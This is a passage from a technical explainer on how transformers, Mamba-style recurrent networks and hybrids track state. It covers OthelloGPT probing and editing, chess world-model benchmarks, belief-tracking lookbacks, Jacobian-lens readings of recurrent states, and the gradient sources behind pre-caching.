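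These edits are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after erasure, because they change the network's predictions to fit a specific different board. The edits have to cover enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that otherwise information from earlier layers survives in the residual stream, or later layers repair the change. The test measures only the next prediction, so it doesn't show whether later positions in the sequence use the board information at this one.

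### Local rules instead of a replay

With only 8 layers, OthelloGPT can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time. Its first layer computes much of the board without building on any earlier board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear board probe works even on a single-layer Othello transformer.

Empty squares are easy to track, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to the current position. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before that step and 98.9 percent right after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" code.

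The colors take longer because discs can flip many times. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. By the sixth layer, a linear probe for these flips reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed flips against false alarms) of 97 percent. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc reduced the network's mistakes, measured against the correspondingly changed board, from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this information too.

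*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes how attention might use these flips. At a given layer, the network combines an earlier layer's estimate of a square's color with information from roughly the last ten moves. In one example, the estimate at move 18 marked D3 as white, but the record at move 16 showed that D3 had flipped to black, and attention corrected the estimate. A simplified version of this mechanism, which kept only a few directions of the residual stream, matched the real attention layer's output on 81.8 percent of occupied squares over 64,000 games.

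OthelloGPT therefore doesn't defer all its computation. It computes the flips at each move, and later positions in the sequence can read them one layer up. This method improves many rough estimates of the board in parallel, whereas a replay, which the model's depth rules out, would need a complete and correct board at every step.

The individual steps seem to be many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played at one end of a row and the next two squares are occupied, the disc on the nearer square has probably flipped. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues for this account, though it doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm behind the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes what individual neurons do with decision trees, a method that suits a network made of such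 rules.

The end of the game is also consistent with this. From about move 30, the network sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common as the board fills up. Nanda and colleagues found the same result when they required only 90 percent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But the board still matters, because editing the network's representation of it after move 30 reduced the mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11.

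The board code also covers squares that don't affect the next move. It was much weaker in a smaller Othello transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained without adjusting the computation at earlier positions in the move sequence to help later predictions.

### Recurrent networks on Othello

Recurrent designs can also learn Othello from move lists. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained recurrent networks, state-space models and a transformer on the game, and each model's most likely next move was legal about 90 percent of the time or more. The designs therefore differ little in legal play, but the transformer did worse than the others at transferring what it had learned to new tasks.

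The developer alxndrTL has also evaluated Mamba on Othello in an open-source project. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, a report by another independent developer, bases a rule of thumb on that project and its own trials. It recommends giving Mamba about twice as many layers as a transformer, then removing a few to make room for a larger recurrent state. The doubling partly compensates for a difference in what counts as a layer, since a transformer layer includes both attention and an MLP, while a Mamba block has no separate MLP.

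### LSTMs and transformers on chess

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) was the first careful comparison on chess, and it predates Mamba. The researchers trained several designs on games between people. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, which let them test a network without a probe. After a series of moves, they added the starting square of the next move, such as f1, and the network had to continue with a square that the piece on f1 could legally reach. A network that fails to track which piece is there, or what blocks its path, will often get this wrong.

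The table shows how often the top prediction was legal when the starting square came from the move actually played. The 1,000 test positions occurred 51 to 100 moves into games, counting each player's turn as a move.

| Design | 15,000 training games | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Transformer, attention limited to the last 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% |
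| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

Reformer and Performer are transformers that approximate attention to reduce computation. The published results for Performer and the 50-token transformer are identical on all five measures at 200,000 games, which may be a copying error.

In chess, as in Othello, the current position (including a few facts such as castling rights) is enough to determine which moves are legal. Toshniwal and colleagues' conclusion that the networks need access to the whole game therefore describes what happened in training rather than what the task requires. The LSTM's disadvantage shrank from 19 percentage points at 50,000 games to 4 at 200,000, which suggests that it needed more data to learn how to update the position.

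The 50-token transformer can attend to only the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves, which is fewer than half of the moves in any test game. If the limit applies separately in each layer, as is usual, information about older moves can still reach the current position by passing from layer to layer, and twelve layers are enough to reach back to the start of any of these games. This network had to carry some of the state forward. Unless the suspicious row is wrong, it did only slightly worse than full attention once it had enough data.

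Toshniwal and colleagues also inserted the names of pieces at random during training, so that they could ask the model directly where a piece was. When they asked about the kind of piece that moved next, the transformer trained on 200,000 games always gave the square of a piece of that kind that could legally move. For other kinds, it did so 99.6 percent of the time. They didn't report this test for the LSTM.

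### A chess Mamba and a chess transformer

*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* compares a Mamba model and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters. Both learned to predict, one character at a time, the text of games from the website Lichess, with the same data, hyperparameters and training schedule. The developer then had them play against a weak chess engine.

| | Mamba | Transformer |
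|---|---|---|
| Games won, normal start | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| Games won after 20 random opening moves | 45.6% | 42.4% |

Random openings lead to positions unlike those in the training games, so a network that mostly recalled familiar sequences should play much worse from them. Both networks won about 40 percent fewer games after random openings. These similar drops give no sign that one network relied more on familiar openings than the other.

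Mamba's lead is too small to establish that it is the better design. The report's final matches, against a different engine, used 1,000 games. If this comparison used as many, the 3.7-point difference would be slightly less than two standard errors. Mamba was ahead throughout training, which is some evidence in its favor, but the developer had tried three configurations of Mamba and describes no such search for the transformer. Playing strength also depends on strategy, not just on tracking the position.

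The developer then studied only Mamba's activations. Linear probes on them predicted a chess engine's evaluation of the position, the change in that evaluation after Mamba's last move, and the material balance, which counts the value of each side's remaining pieces. The material probe was accurate overall. Ordinary chess notation records the square of a capture but not the captured piece, so tracking the material balance correctly requires some knowledge of what stood there. But a network could estimate the balance fairly well without knowing where every piece is. The developer left probes for individual pieces to future work.

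Chess transformers do encode the board in a form that a probe can read square by square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports an F1 score of 0.99 for a linear probe, which again works only when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" rather than white and black. The researchers read the board only at the periods in the game text, because the correct position is unclear in the middle of a move such as "Nf3". A probe on a Mamba model would also need to be limited to points where the position is clear.

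### Exact positions in CHESS-WORLD-MODEL

In the most thorough comparison of the designs, *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons used 10 million human games to train each network to output the complete position after every move, instead of having it learn from moves alone. Each position has 75 labels. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares, and the other 11 cover whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant captures, the move number and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

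The four designs are a transformer, SLiCE with blocks of 8, Mamba-3, and Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of eigenvalues. Each has versions with 1, 2, 4 and 6 layers. Walker and Lyons used 1,728 short training runs to choose the settings, then trained for longer with the best ones.

Walker and Lyons tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Random games last 328 moves on average and human games 69, so they also made a version with each random game cut to the length of a human one. The table shows the percentage of correct positions on the human games and the shortened random games.

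| Parameters | Games | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million | Human | 26.69 | 41.23 | 51.97 | 49.47 |
| | Random | 12.38 | 19.44 | 26.47 | 23.68 |
| About 8 million | Human | 74.44 | 96.57 | 98.13 | 99.12 |
| | Random | 39.10 | 74.65 | 81.62 | 88.43 |
| About 18 million | Human | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| | Random | 92.51 | 94.40 | 97.52 | 98.06 |
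| About 40 million | Human | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| | Random | 97.38 | 96.60 | 99.03 | 98.71 |

The recurrent designs have a large lead at the two smaller sizes. Above those sizes, results on human games no longer differ clearly between designs. On random games, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are still ahead at the largest size, but the transformer has overtaken SLiCE.

Memorized games don't explain the high scores on human play. About 17 percent of the test positions came from move sequences that also occur in the training games, but the largest networks were at least 99.93 percent accurate on the rest. The random games contain no unfamiliar tokens, since every move in them also appears somewhere in the training data.

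Chess in this notation suits linear recurrent layers better than Othello does. Each token names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so most moves change the board only by moving the content of one square to another. A layer that stores the content of each square can make this update with a matrix that depends only on the token. A move to an empty square swaps the contents of two squares, which DeltaNet can do with one reflection. Captures, castling and en passant need more than one reflection. In Othello, the discs to flip depend on the current board as well as the move, so the token alone doesn't determine the update.

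The transformer can avoid replaying the game here too. To identify the piece on a square, it only has to trace that piece back through its earlier moves, and often the shape of the last move is enough, since no other piece moves like a knight, for example. This may be why six layers are enough for most positions in games of ordinary length. Nobody has examined these networks' activations to see whether they use either method.

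### Longer games and weaker updates

On the full-length random games, Mamba-3 is still the best of the largest networks, and the transformer is still third. SLiCE rises from fourth to second, and Gated DeltaNet falls from second to fourth, with a score of 61 percent.

| Percentage correct, full-length random games | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 labels | 72.93 | 73.46 | 81.13 | 61.19 |
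| All 64 squares | 81.25 | 84.97 | 92.08 | 87.44 |
| Both counters | 84.85 | 84.77 | 86.99 | 65.92 |
| All 75 labels, 240 to 260 moves into the game | 72.82 | 82.01 | 88.26 | 13.23 |

Gated DeltaNet loses mainly on the counters. It tracks the squares of the board better than SLiCE does, and all three recurrent designs track them better than the transformer. The trouble with the counters is probably due in part to human games rarely lasting long enough to provide examples of high move numbers. After 500 moves, no network predicted any position completely correctly, though each still got between 93 and 97 percent of the individual labels right.

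With Mamba-3, 89 percent of the shortened random games were free of errors from start to finish, but only 11 percent of the full-length ones were. With the transformer, the figures were 77 and 5 percent.

Walker and Lyons also replaced each recurrent design with a related but less expressive one. The table shows how many percentage points the more expressive design gained on the shortened random games.

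| Parameters | SLiCE: blocks instead of a diagonal | Mamba-3 instead of Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet: negative eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 22.18 | 13.20 | 8.05 |
| About 18 million | 7.51 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| About 40 million | 5.34 | 3.23 | −0.15 |

The Gated DeltaNet comparison is the cleanest because both versions have the same number of parameters. In that comparison, the advantage disappears at the largest size. Extra parameters can't fully explain the benefit of SLiCE's blocks, since the block version with 18.6 million parameters beat the diagonal one with 27.2 million. Mamba-3's lead over Mamba-2 may have causes other than its rotations.

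Mamba-2, which can't indefinitely track whether a toggled lamp is on, still got 95.80 percent of positions right on the shortened random games. On the full-length games, it got 50 percent right and Mamba-3 got 81 percent. A weak update rule can go largely unnoticed at familiar lengths if the network has enough layers. All these figures come from one final training run per configuration. The published error margins cover the choice of test games but not the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

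### Tracking the board with and without labels

CHESS-WORLD-MODEL tests whether a design can learn to track a position when training supplies the correct board after every move, not whether it would do so if trained only to predict the next move, as OthelloGPT was. The labels reward a network for getting every square right at every step. Next-move prediction rewards only what helps the prediction, so a transformer could leave part of the board uncomputed until a later move depends on it. The labels also require the final output to contain the state, so the scores don't show in which layer the state forms or whether the network carries it forward.

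A study could connect these two kinds of evidence by training a transformer and a recurrent network on the same bare move lists, reading the content of every square from the activations of both, and then editing the activations to change those squares and see whether the predicted moves change. In the recurrent network, the probes and edits would also have to cover the recurrent states. None of the chess studies does all of this. Toshniwal and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same games but tested only their outputs. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* matched the training but probed only Mamba, and not for individual squares. The OthelloGPT studies probed and edited activations, but only in transformers.

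## Where do language models keep what a text said earlier?

In a board game, a researcher can list every square and check what a network has recorded about it, but ordinary text has no such list. To continue a story, a language model may need information such as which box an object is in, which words a list contained, or which unnamed person links two facts.

### Facts left where the text states them

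In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer transformer, answers questions about very short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model first labels each name and each container as the first or second in the story. Attention then copies these labels to the position of the drink, so the vector at "coffee" records that it goes with the second person and the second container. To answer the question, the last position first uses the labels of Carla and the cup to retrieve the label "second drink". Some layers later, it uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a *lookback*.

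They tested this with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the vector contained the word by then. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have meant "first drink" at those layers, and the later layers looked up the first drink in the original story. The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

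The transformer therefore does part of the work early, when it attaches the labels to the drink, and defers the lookup until the question. It can also use labels other than order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes another route, in which the model stores a pointer to an entity at the item the entity goes with, and follows that pointer back when it processes the question.

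### Boxes whose contents change

In the drinks stories, nothing changes after the text has stated it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then change them, with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the", for the model to complete. The researchers compared two kinds of linear probe on CodeLlama-13B, a transformer. One kind predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

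For objects that the text mentioned, the first kind of probe was right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The second kind reached nearly 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes read the final "the". By then the text has specified which box matters, so the model could have dropped information about the others. But Tang and colleagues also probed the period token after the last operation, before the question begins, and got worse results. They found no sign of a running list of all the boxes.

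The model seems to gather all the relevant statements at once. If it instead applied the operations one by one at the last position, with each layer handling the next change, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers, and they were not. In the shuffling tasks of Li and colleagues, by contrast, transformers combined updates over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because their texts name each object outright, so the model can look the objects up without following the changes.

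This approach is weak at handling removals. When a text says that an object was removed from a box, the model attaches a tag to the object that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it left. This should cause errors when a coin is taken out of one box and later put into another. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed that they occur, and partly fixed them by canceling the tag.

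No study has yet run the same probes on a state-space model and a transformer with matched training on texts like these. The closest work, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, compares only the models' answers. It introduces StateBench, which tests whether a network can follow the values of variables in a program. Its four levels of difficulty cover variables that never change, variables that get new fixed values, variables that depend on their own old value (such as adding 5), and variables that take or exchange each other's values. The boxes task is like the second level, because each operation names its object.

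When trained on the same StateBench data, networks with recurrent layers stayed accurate on much longer programs at the first three levels, but only to a limited extent at the fourth. Transformers trained on that data failed on longer programs even at the first level and did not learn the fourth at all. Pretraining on ordinary text and code did not remove the difficulty. Open models of every design did well with constants, did clearly worse with overwritten values, and failed at the fourth level. The leading closed models handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy at the other two fell steeply as the programs got longer.

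### Facts and features in Mamba's residual stream

Early work on Mamba found more similarities to transformers than differences. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) studied facts that a model learns in training, such as the city where a landmark stands. They replaced activations from one prompt with those from another to see which ones affected the model's output. In the middle layers, the effect was strong at the last token of the subject, and in the later layers it was strongest at the last token of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern. Inserting new facts by making a small change to one weight matrix also worked in both architectures.

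Despite this similarity, a transformer moves information between the two places through attention, while Mamba does so through its recurrent states and convolution buffers.

A comparison of learned features has the same gap. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features to the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They report that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature.

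That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The similarity score is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. The highest score was 0.41, and the researchers counted two features as "aligned" if they scored above 0.35, a threshold chosen after seeing the scores. Two unrelated features that are each active on a random half of the tokens would score 0.33, and the study has no baseline of random pairs. The study also read only the residual stream, so it doesn't show what Mamba carries forward.

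### The Jacobian lens

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid examined the recurrent state itself. They adapted the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later in the text.

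To build it for layer $\ell$, researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which leaves one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_{\ell,t})$$

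Here $t'$ is any position from $t$ onward, and $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, which scores every word in the vocabulary. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that all layers encode words the same way. Unlike a probe, neither lens needs labeled training data. The Jacobian lens can show only words that are single tokens.

For a recurrent state $s_t$, Wang and Reid have to count two routes to the output. The state affects what the block reads out at position $t$, and it also affects the next state. If $r_t$ is the effect through the current readout and $g_t$ the total effect, then

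$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

where $A_{t+1}$ is the matrix that carries the state forward. Calculating backward from the end of the prompt gives $g_t$ at every position, and averaging as before gives a lens for the state. Both lenses translate into the coordinates of the final layer, so their results can simply be added.

The averaging makes the lens a poor tool for some kinds of state. If a state tracks the lamp by changing sign at every T, its effect on a later answer depends on whether the number of T's in between is odd or even, so the effects largely cancel in the average. The lens suits a word that keeps its meaning as the text goes on, such as the name of a city.

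### What the state reveals about unspoken concepts

Wang and Reid studied Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion. They added the transformer Pythia-2.8B for comparison, and the hybrid Nemotron-3.5, which has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token.

The prompts come from six families of tasks, each with a known intermediate concept that the model may need but does not have to say. One prompt asks, in effect, which country lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. The concept is "Seattle" and the answer "Canada". The score depends on the best rank that the concept reaches in any block. Rank 1 counts as 1, rank 10 as 0.5, and a rank below 100 as 0. These are the averages for Mamba-2:

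| Task family | Residual stream, logit lens | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Recurrent state | Stream and state together | State with its numbers scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Mapping between languages | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
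| Word association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state beats the residual stream on five of the six families in Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four in the other version of Mamba-3. In every Mamba model, the state and the residual stream together beat the residual stream alone on at least five families.

Two of the largest gaps between the state and the stream are on order of operations and typo correction. On order of operations, the state scores 0.795 and the stream 0.460 with the Jacobian lens. The simpler logit lens gets 0.647 from the same stream, so more than half of the gap comes from the Jacobian lens reading the stream badly. On typo correction, the state scores 0.706 and the stream 0.303, and both lenses do poorly on the stream. But the current token has only just written the correction into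 the state, and the result changes if the state is read before that token's update, so this score is not evidence of memory over a distance.

### A city that persists and a month that does not

To see whether the state keeps a concept, Wang and Reid followed "Seattle" through the Space Needle prompt in Mamba-2. Both lenses show the city at the end of the word "Needle". In the state of block 28, it ranks first from there to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 in every block while the model processes the words about the northern border, then returns to first place at the last token.

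Here the stream seems to compute a concept, which the state keeps until the stream needs it again. Another prompt, which asks for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, shows a different pattern. "May" appears in the residual stream near the end and never enters the state's top 100, yet Mamba-2 correctly answers 5. The model may have carried "emerald" forward and worked out the month only at the end. A recurrent network has to store a fact when it reads it, but it can draw conclusions from that fact later. The state might instead have contained the month in a form the lens misses.

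To avoid relying on chosen examples, Wang and Reid also tested the models on lists of 80 words, such as 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. They counted how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top five in at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1's state, 6.7 for Mamba-2's and 5.9 for Mamba-3's. The count depends heavily on how many blocks the researchers read, and it was 0.3 when they read only some of Mamba-1's. A second method, which breaks the translated state down into up to 25 words, found between 18 and 19 list words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

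Pythia's residual stream showed only 2.1 words, but a transformer does not need to keep the list there because its cache has an entry for every word. The comparison therefore does not show that Mamba remembers more. The counts also do not measure how many words a model could recite, because no one tested that. The models differ in size, training data and vocabulary, so no difference between them can be attributed to design alone.

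### Edits that change a word but not the reasoning

Wang and Reid then edited the concepts that the lens reveals. In the easier test, a model was about to name a country, such as Canada, and the edit succeeded if Brazil became one of the model's five most likely next words. In the harder test, they changed an intermediate concept and checked for the answer that follows from the new concept. If Newton replaces Einstein, for example, the first name should change to Isaac.

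The experiments used two editing methods. A *swap* exchanges how strongly the activation points toward the two words, which can weaken the new word if it is already the stronger one. *Guarded steering* always pushes toward the new word. In the recurrent models and the hybrid, both methods edited the residual stream and the state together.

| Model | New word in top five: swap | New word in top five: guarded steering | Two-step answers right before editing | New two-step answer: swap | New two-step answer: guarded steering |
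|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 20 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 25 of 90 | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 27 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 49 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 19 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

Guarded steering often makes a model say a chosen word, even when it edits only the recurrent state. On Mamba-2, such edits worked in 258 of 335 trials, while random edits of the same size never did. But guarded steering rarely changes the model's reasoning. After the change from Einstein to Newton, all four models with recurrent states answered "Newton". Combining the edits can even make results worse. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing both never did. The two methods make changes of different sizes, so their success rates don't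 show which is more efficient.

Removing concepts from Mamba-2's state gave no evidence that the model depends on what the lens reads there. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the states of the middle blocks, all 37 answers that had been right stayed right. The same operation on the residual stream left only 22 of the 37 right. As with single probe directions, the state may have contained other copies of the information that the removal missed. So far, these experiments are much stronger evidence that earlier content can be read from Mamba's state than that the model reasons with it in that form.

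### Hybrids split the work between state and cache

A hybrid can keep a fact in its recurrent state, in its key-value cache or in both. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models read a text, deleted either the state or the cache, and then asked for an answer. With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at retrieving exact items, and with only the state they kept none. They preserved the language of the answer 70 to 80 percent of the time with only the state, and 1 percent of the time with only the cache.

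Afendulev and colleagues also paired the cache from one text with the state from another. The answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second. When the models had only the state, they also accepted words that had never appeared in the text but resembled ones that had, so the state seems to keep the gist of a text rather than its wording.

Other experiments also indicate that exact lookup depends on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found that without attention, retrieval fell to zero in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, but keeping 15 percent of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5, attention matters more for retrieval questions and the recurrent layers matter more for predicting ordinary text.

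The recurrent layers help even in retrieval, by determining which item attention looks up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. They took the three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that does the lookup, and replaced their output at the last position with the output from a prompt that asked about another key. The model then answered the other question in 97 to 99 percent of cases. Replacing the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

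Something similar happens when the question doesn't name the link between two facts. Suppose a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, took the vector at the last position from a story where Alice is in the office and put it into one where she is in the garden. When they did this just before the attention layer that resolves the question, the answer moved toward "garden", so the vector was carrying "Alice" rather than a finished answer. In Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA hybrid, attention accounted for 95 percent of the step from person to place, although only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens use attention.

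These results make Wang and Reid's finding about Nemotron-3.5 hard to interpret. They recovered 3.1 words of the list from its state, fewer than from any of the Mamba models they tested this way. The model may need to store less in its state because its cache stores the exact words, but they did not read the cache.

A hybrid model can also look up earlier information in its recurrent state. Kale and colleagues replaced the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. These layers can no longer use attention. In four of seven hybrids, the replacement raised the odds of Alice's new location relative to her old one by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, though the old location usually remained the top answer. The effect appeared in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 but not in the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and trained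 further to make it, so the design alone does not determine which hybrids use their state this way.

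## Why does a transformer store state it could work out later?

A transformer can predict every token perfectly and still leave the lamp's state out of its final vectors until a "?" appears. Trained transformers often store more than the next prediction requires. OthelloGPT, for example, encodes squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. This is puzzling because training scores each position only on the token that follows it. To explain it, Rofin and colleagues trace how the errors at every position change the network's weights.

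### Three sources of training signal

Training follows the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the total loss $L = \sum_j L_j$. Here $L_j$ is the loss of the prediction at position $j$. Now take the residual stream vector at position $i$ after some layer. A programmer can block the gradient at that vector, which leaves the network's output unchanged but makes training treat the vector as a constant. If $\nabla L_j^{\,\mathrm{b}}$ is the gradient that remains, then

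$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\left(\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\,\mathrm{b}}\right)}_{\text{direct learning}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\,\mathrm{b}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\,\mathrm{b}}}_{\text{weight sharing}}$$

*Direct learning* is the part of the gradient that comes from the vector's effect on the prediction at its own position. *Pre-caching* is the part that comes from its effect on later predictions, which use the vector through attention. The rest of the gradient doesn't pass through the vector, but it can still change what the vector contains because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*.

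At an early T, direct learning doesn't train the network to record whether the lamp is on, since the next token doesn't depend on it. Pre-caching can train it to do so if a later position would do better by fetching the answer than by counting T's. Weight sharing can have the same result even without any benefit to later positions, because the layers that learn to work out the lamp's state at "?" also run at every T.

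### Training without one source or the other

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced *myopic training* to measure pre-caching. In myopic training, later positions can still attend to earlier vectors, but their losses no longer adjust the computation that produced those vectors. Rofin and colleagues combine this with removing weight sharing, by using one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. The second set can still use the cache that the first one produced.

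They tested both sources, non-myopic training and weight sharing, on two small tasks. In *Majority*, the network reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then ten tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the random tokens, but a linear probe could still read it at those positions in ordinary networks. The probe did worst on networks with both myopic training and separate weights, and restoring either source made the feature easier to read. Over the random tokens, most of the signal for this feature came from weight sharing.

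In *Conditioned Majority*, the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the token A. The natural solution takes two layers. The first marks each token that comes right after an A, and the second finds the most common marked token. The marks help only later positions, so myopic training doesn't train the network to make them. Myopic networks got the first token of the second half right 76 percent of the time, with or without shared weights, while networks with pre-caching were right at least 99 percent of the time. Weight sharing can spread a feature to positions that don't need it, but only if the feature already helps the prediction at some other position.

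Wu and colleagues built a task in which the network can defer the work, but only at a high price. At each position the network reads a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ it must output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

and otherwise it just repeats $x_n$. No position needs the sine of its own number. A network can compute that sine anyway and let later positions add up ten stored values, or it can fetch the ten raw numbers when the sum is due and compute all ten sines at once.

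Ordinary two-layer transformers computed the sines in advance, even at $p = 0.01$, when about 90 percent of them are never used. Their loss at that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks of the same size and 1.26 for always answering 0. A transformer may therefore store something it could work out later because the work is easier when many positions each do a little of it. For the lamp this benefit might be small, since one head can count all the T's at once.

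### Board squares that the next move doesn't need

Rofin and colleagues trained a 6-layer transformer on random Othello games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes decoded the useful squares better than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out which source produced the board code, they trained the network once, fitted the probes, and then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and order of games. At each step of the second run, they split the weight update into its three parts and measured how far each part moved the probes' readings toward their final values. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals over training. Positive numbers mean movement toward the final value.

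| Source | Useful squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weight sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning had no clear effect, but both indirect sources helped, with weight sharing probably contributing the most. The model therefore seems to store much of the unneeded part of the board as a by-product of computations that are useful at other positions, where the same squares do decide which moves are legal. Other researchers had found OthelloGPT's board knowledge fragile, especially for boards that share the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues use their result to explain this fragility, since the details that distinguish such boards get no direct signal.

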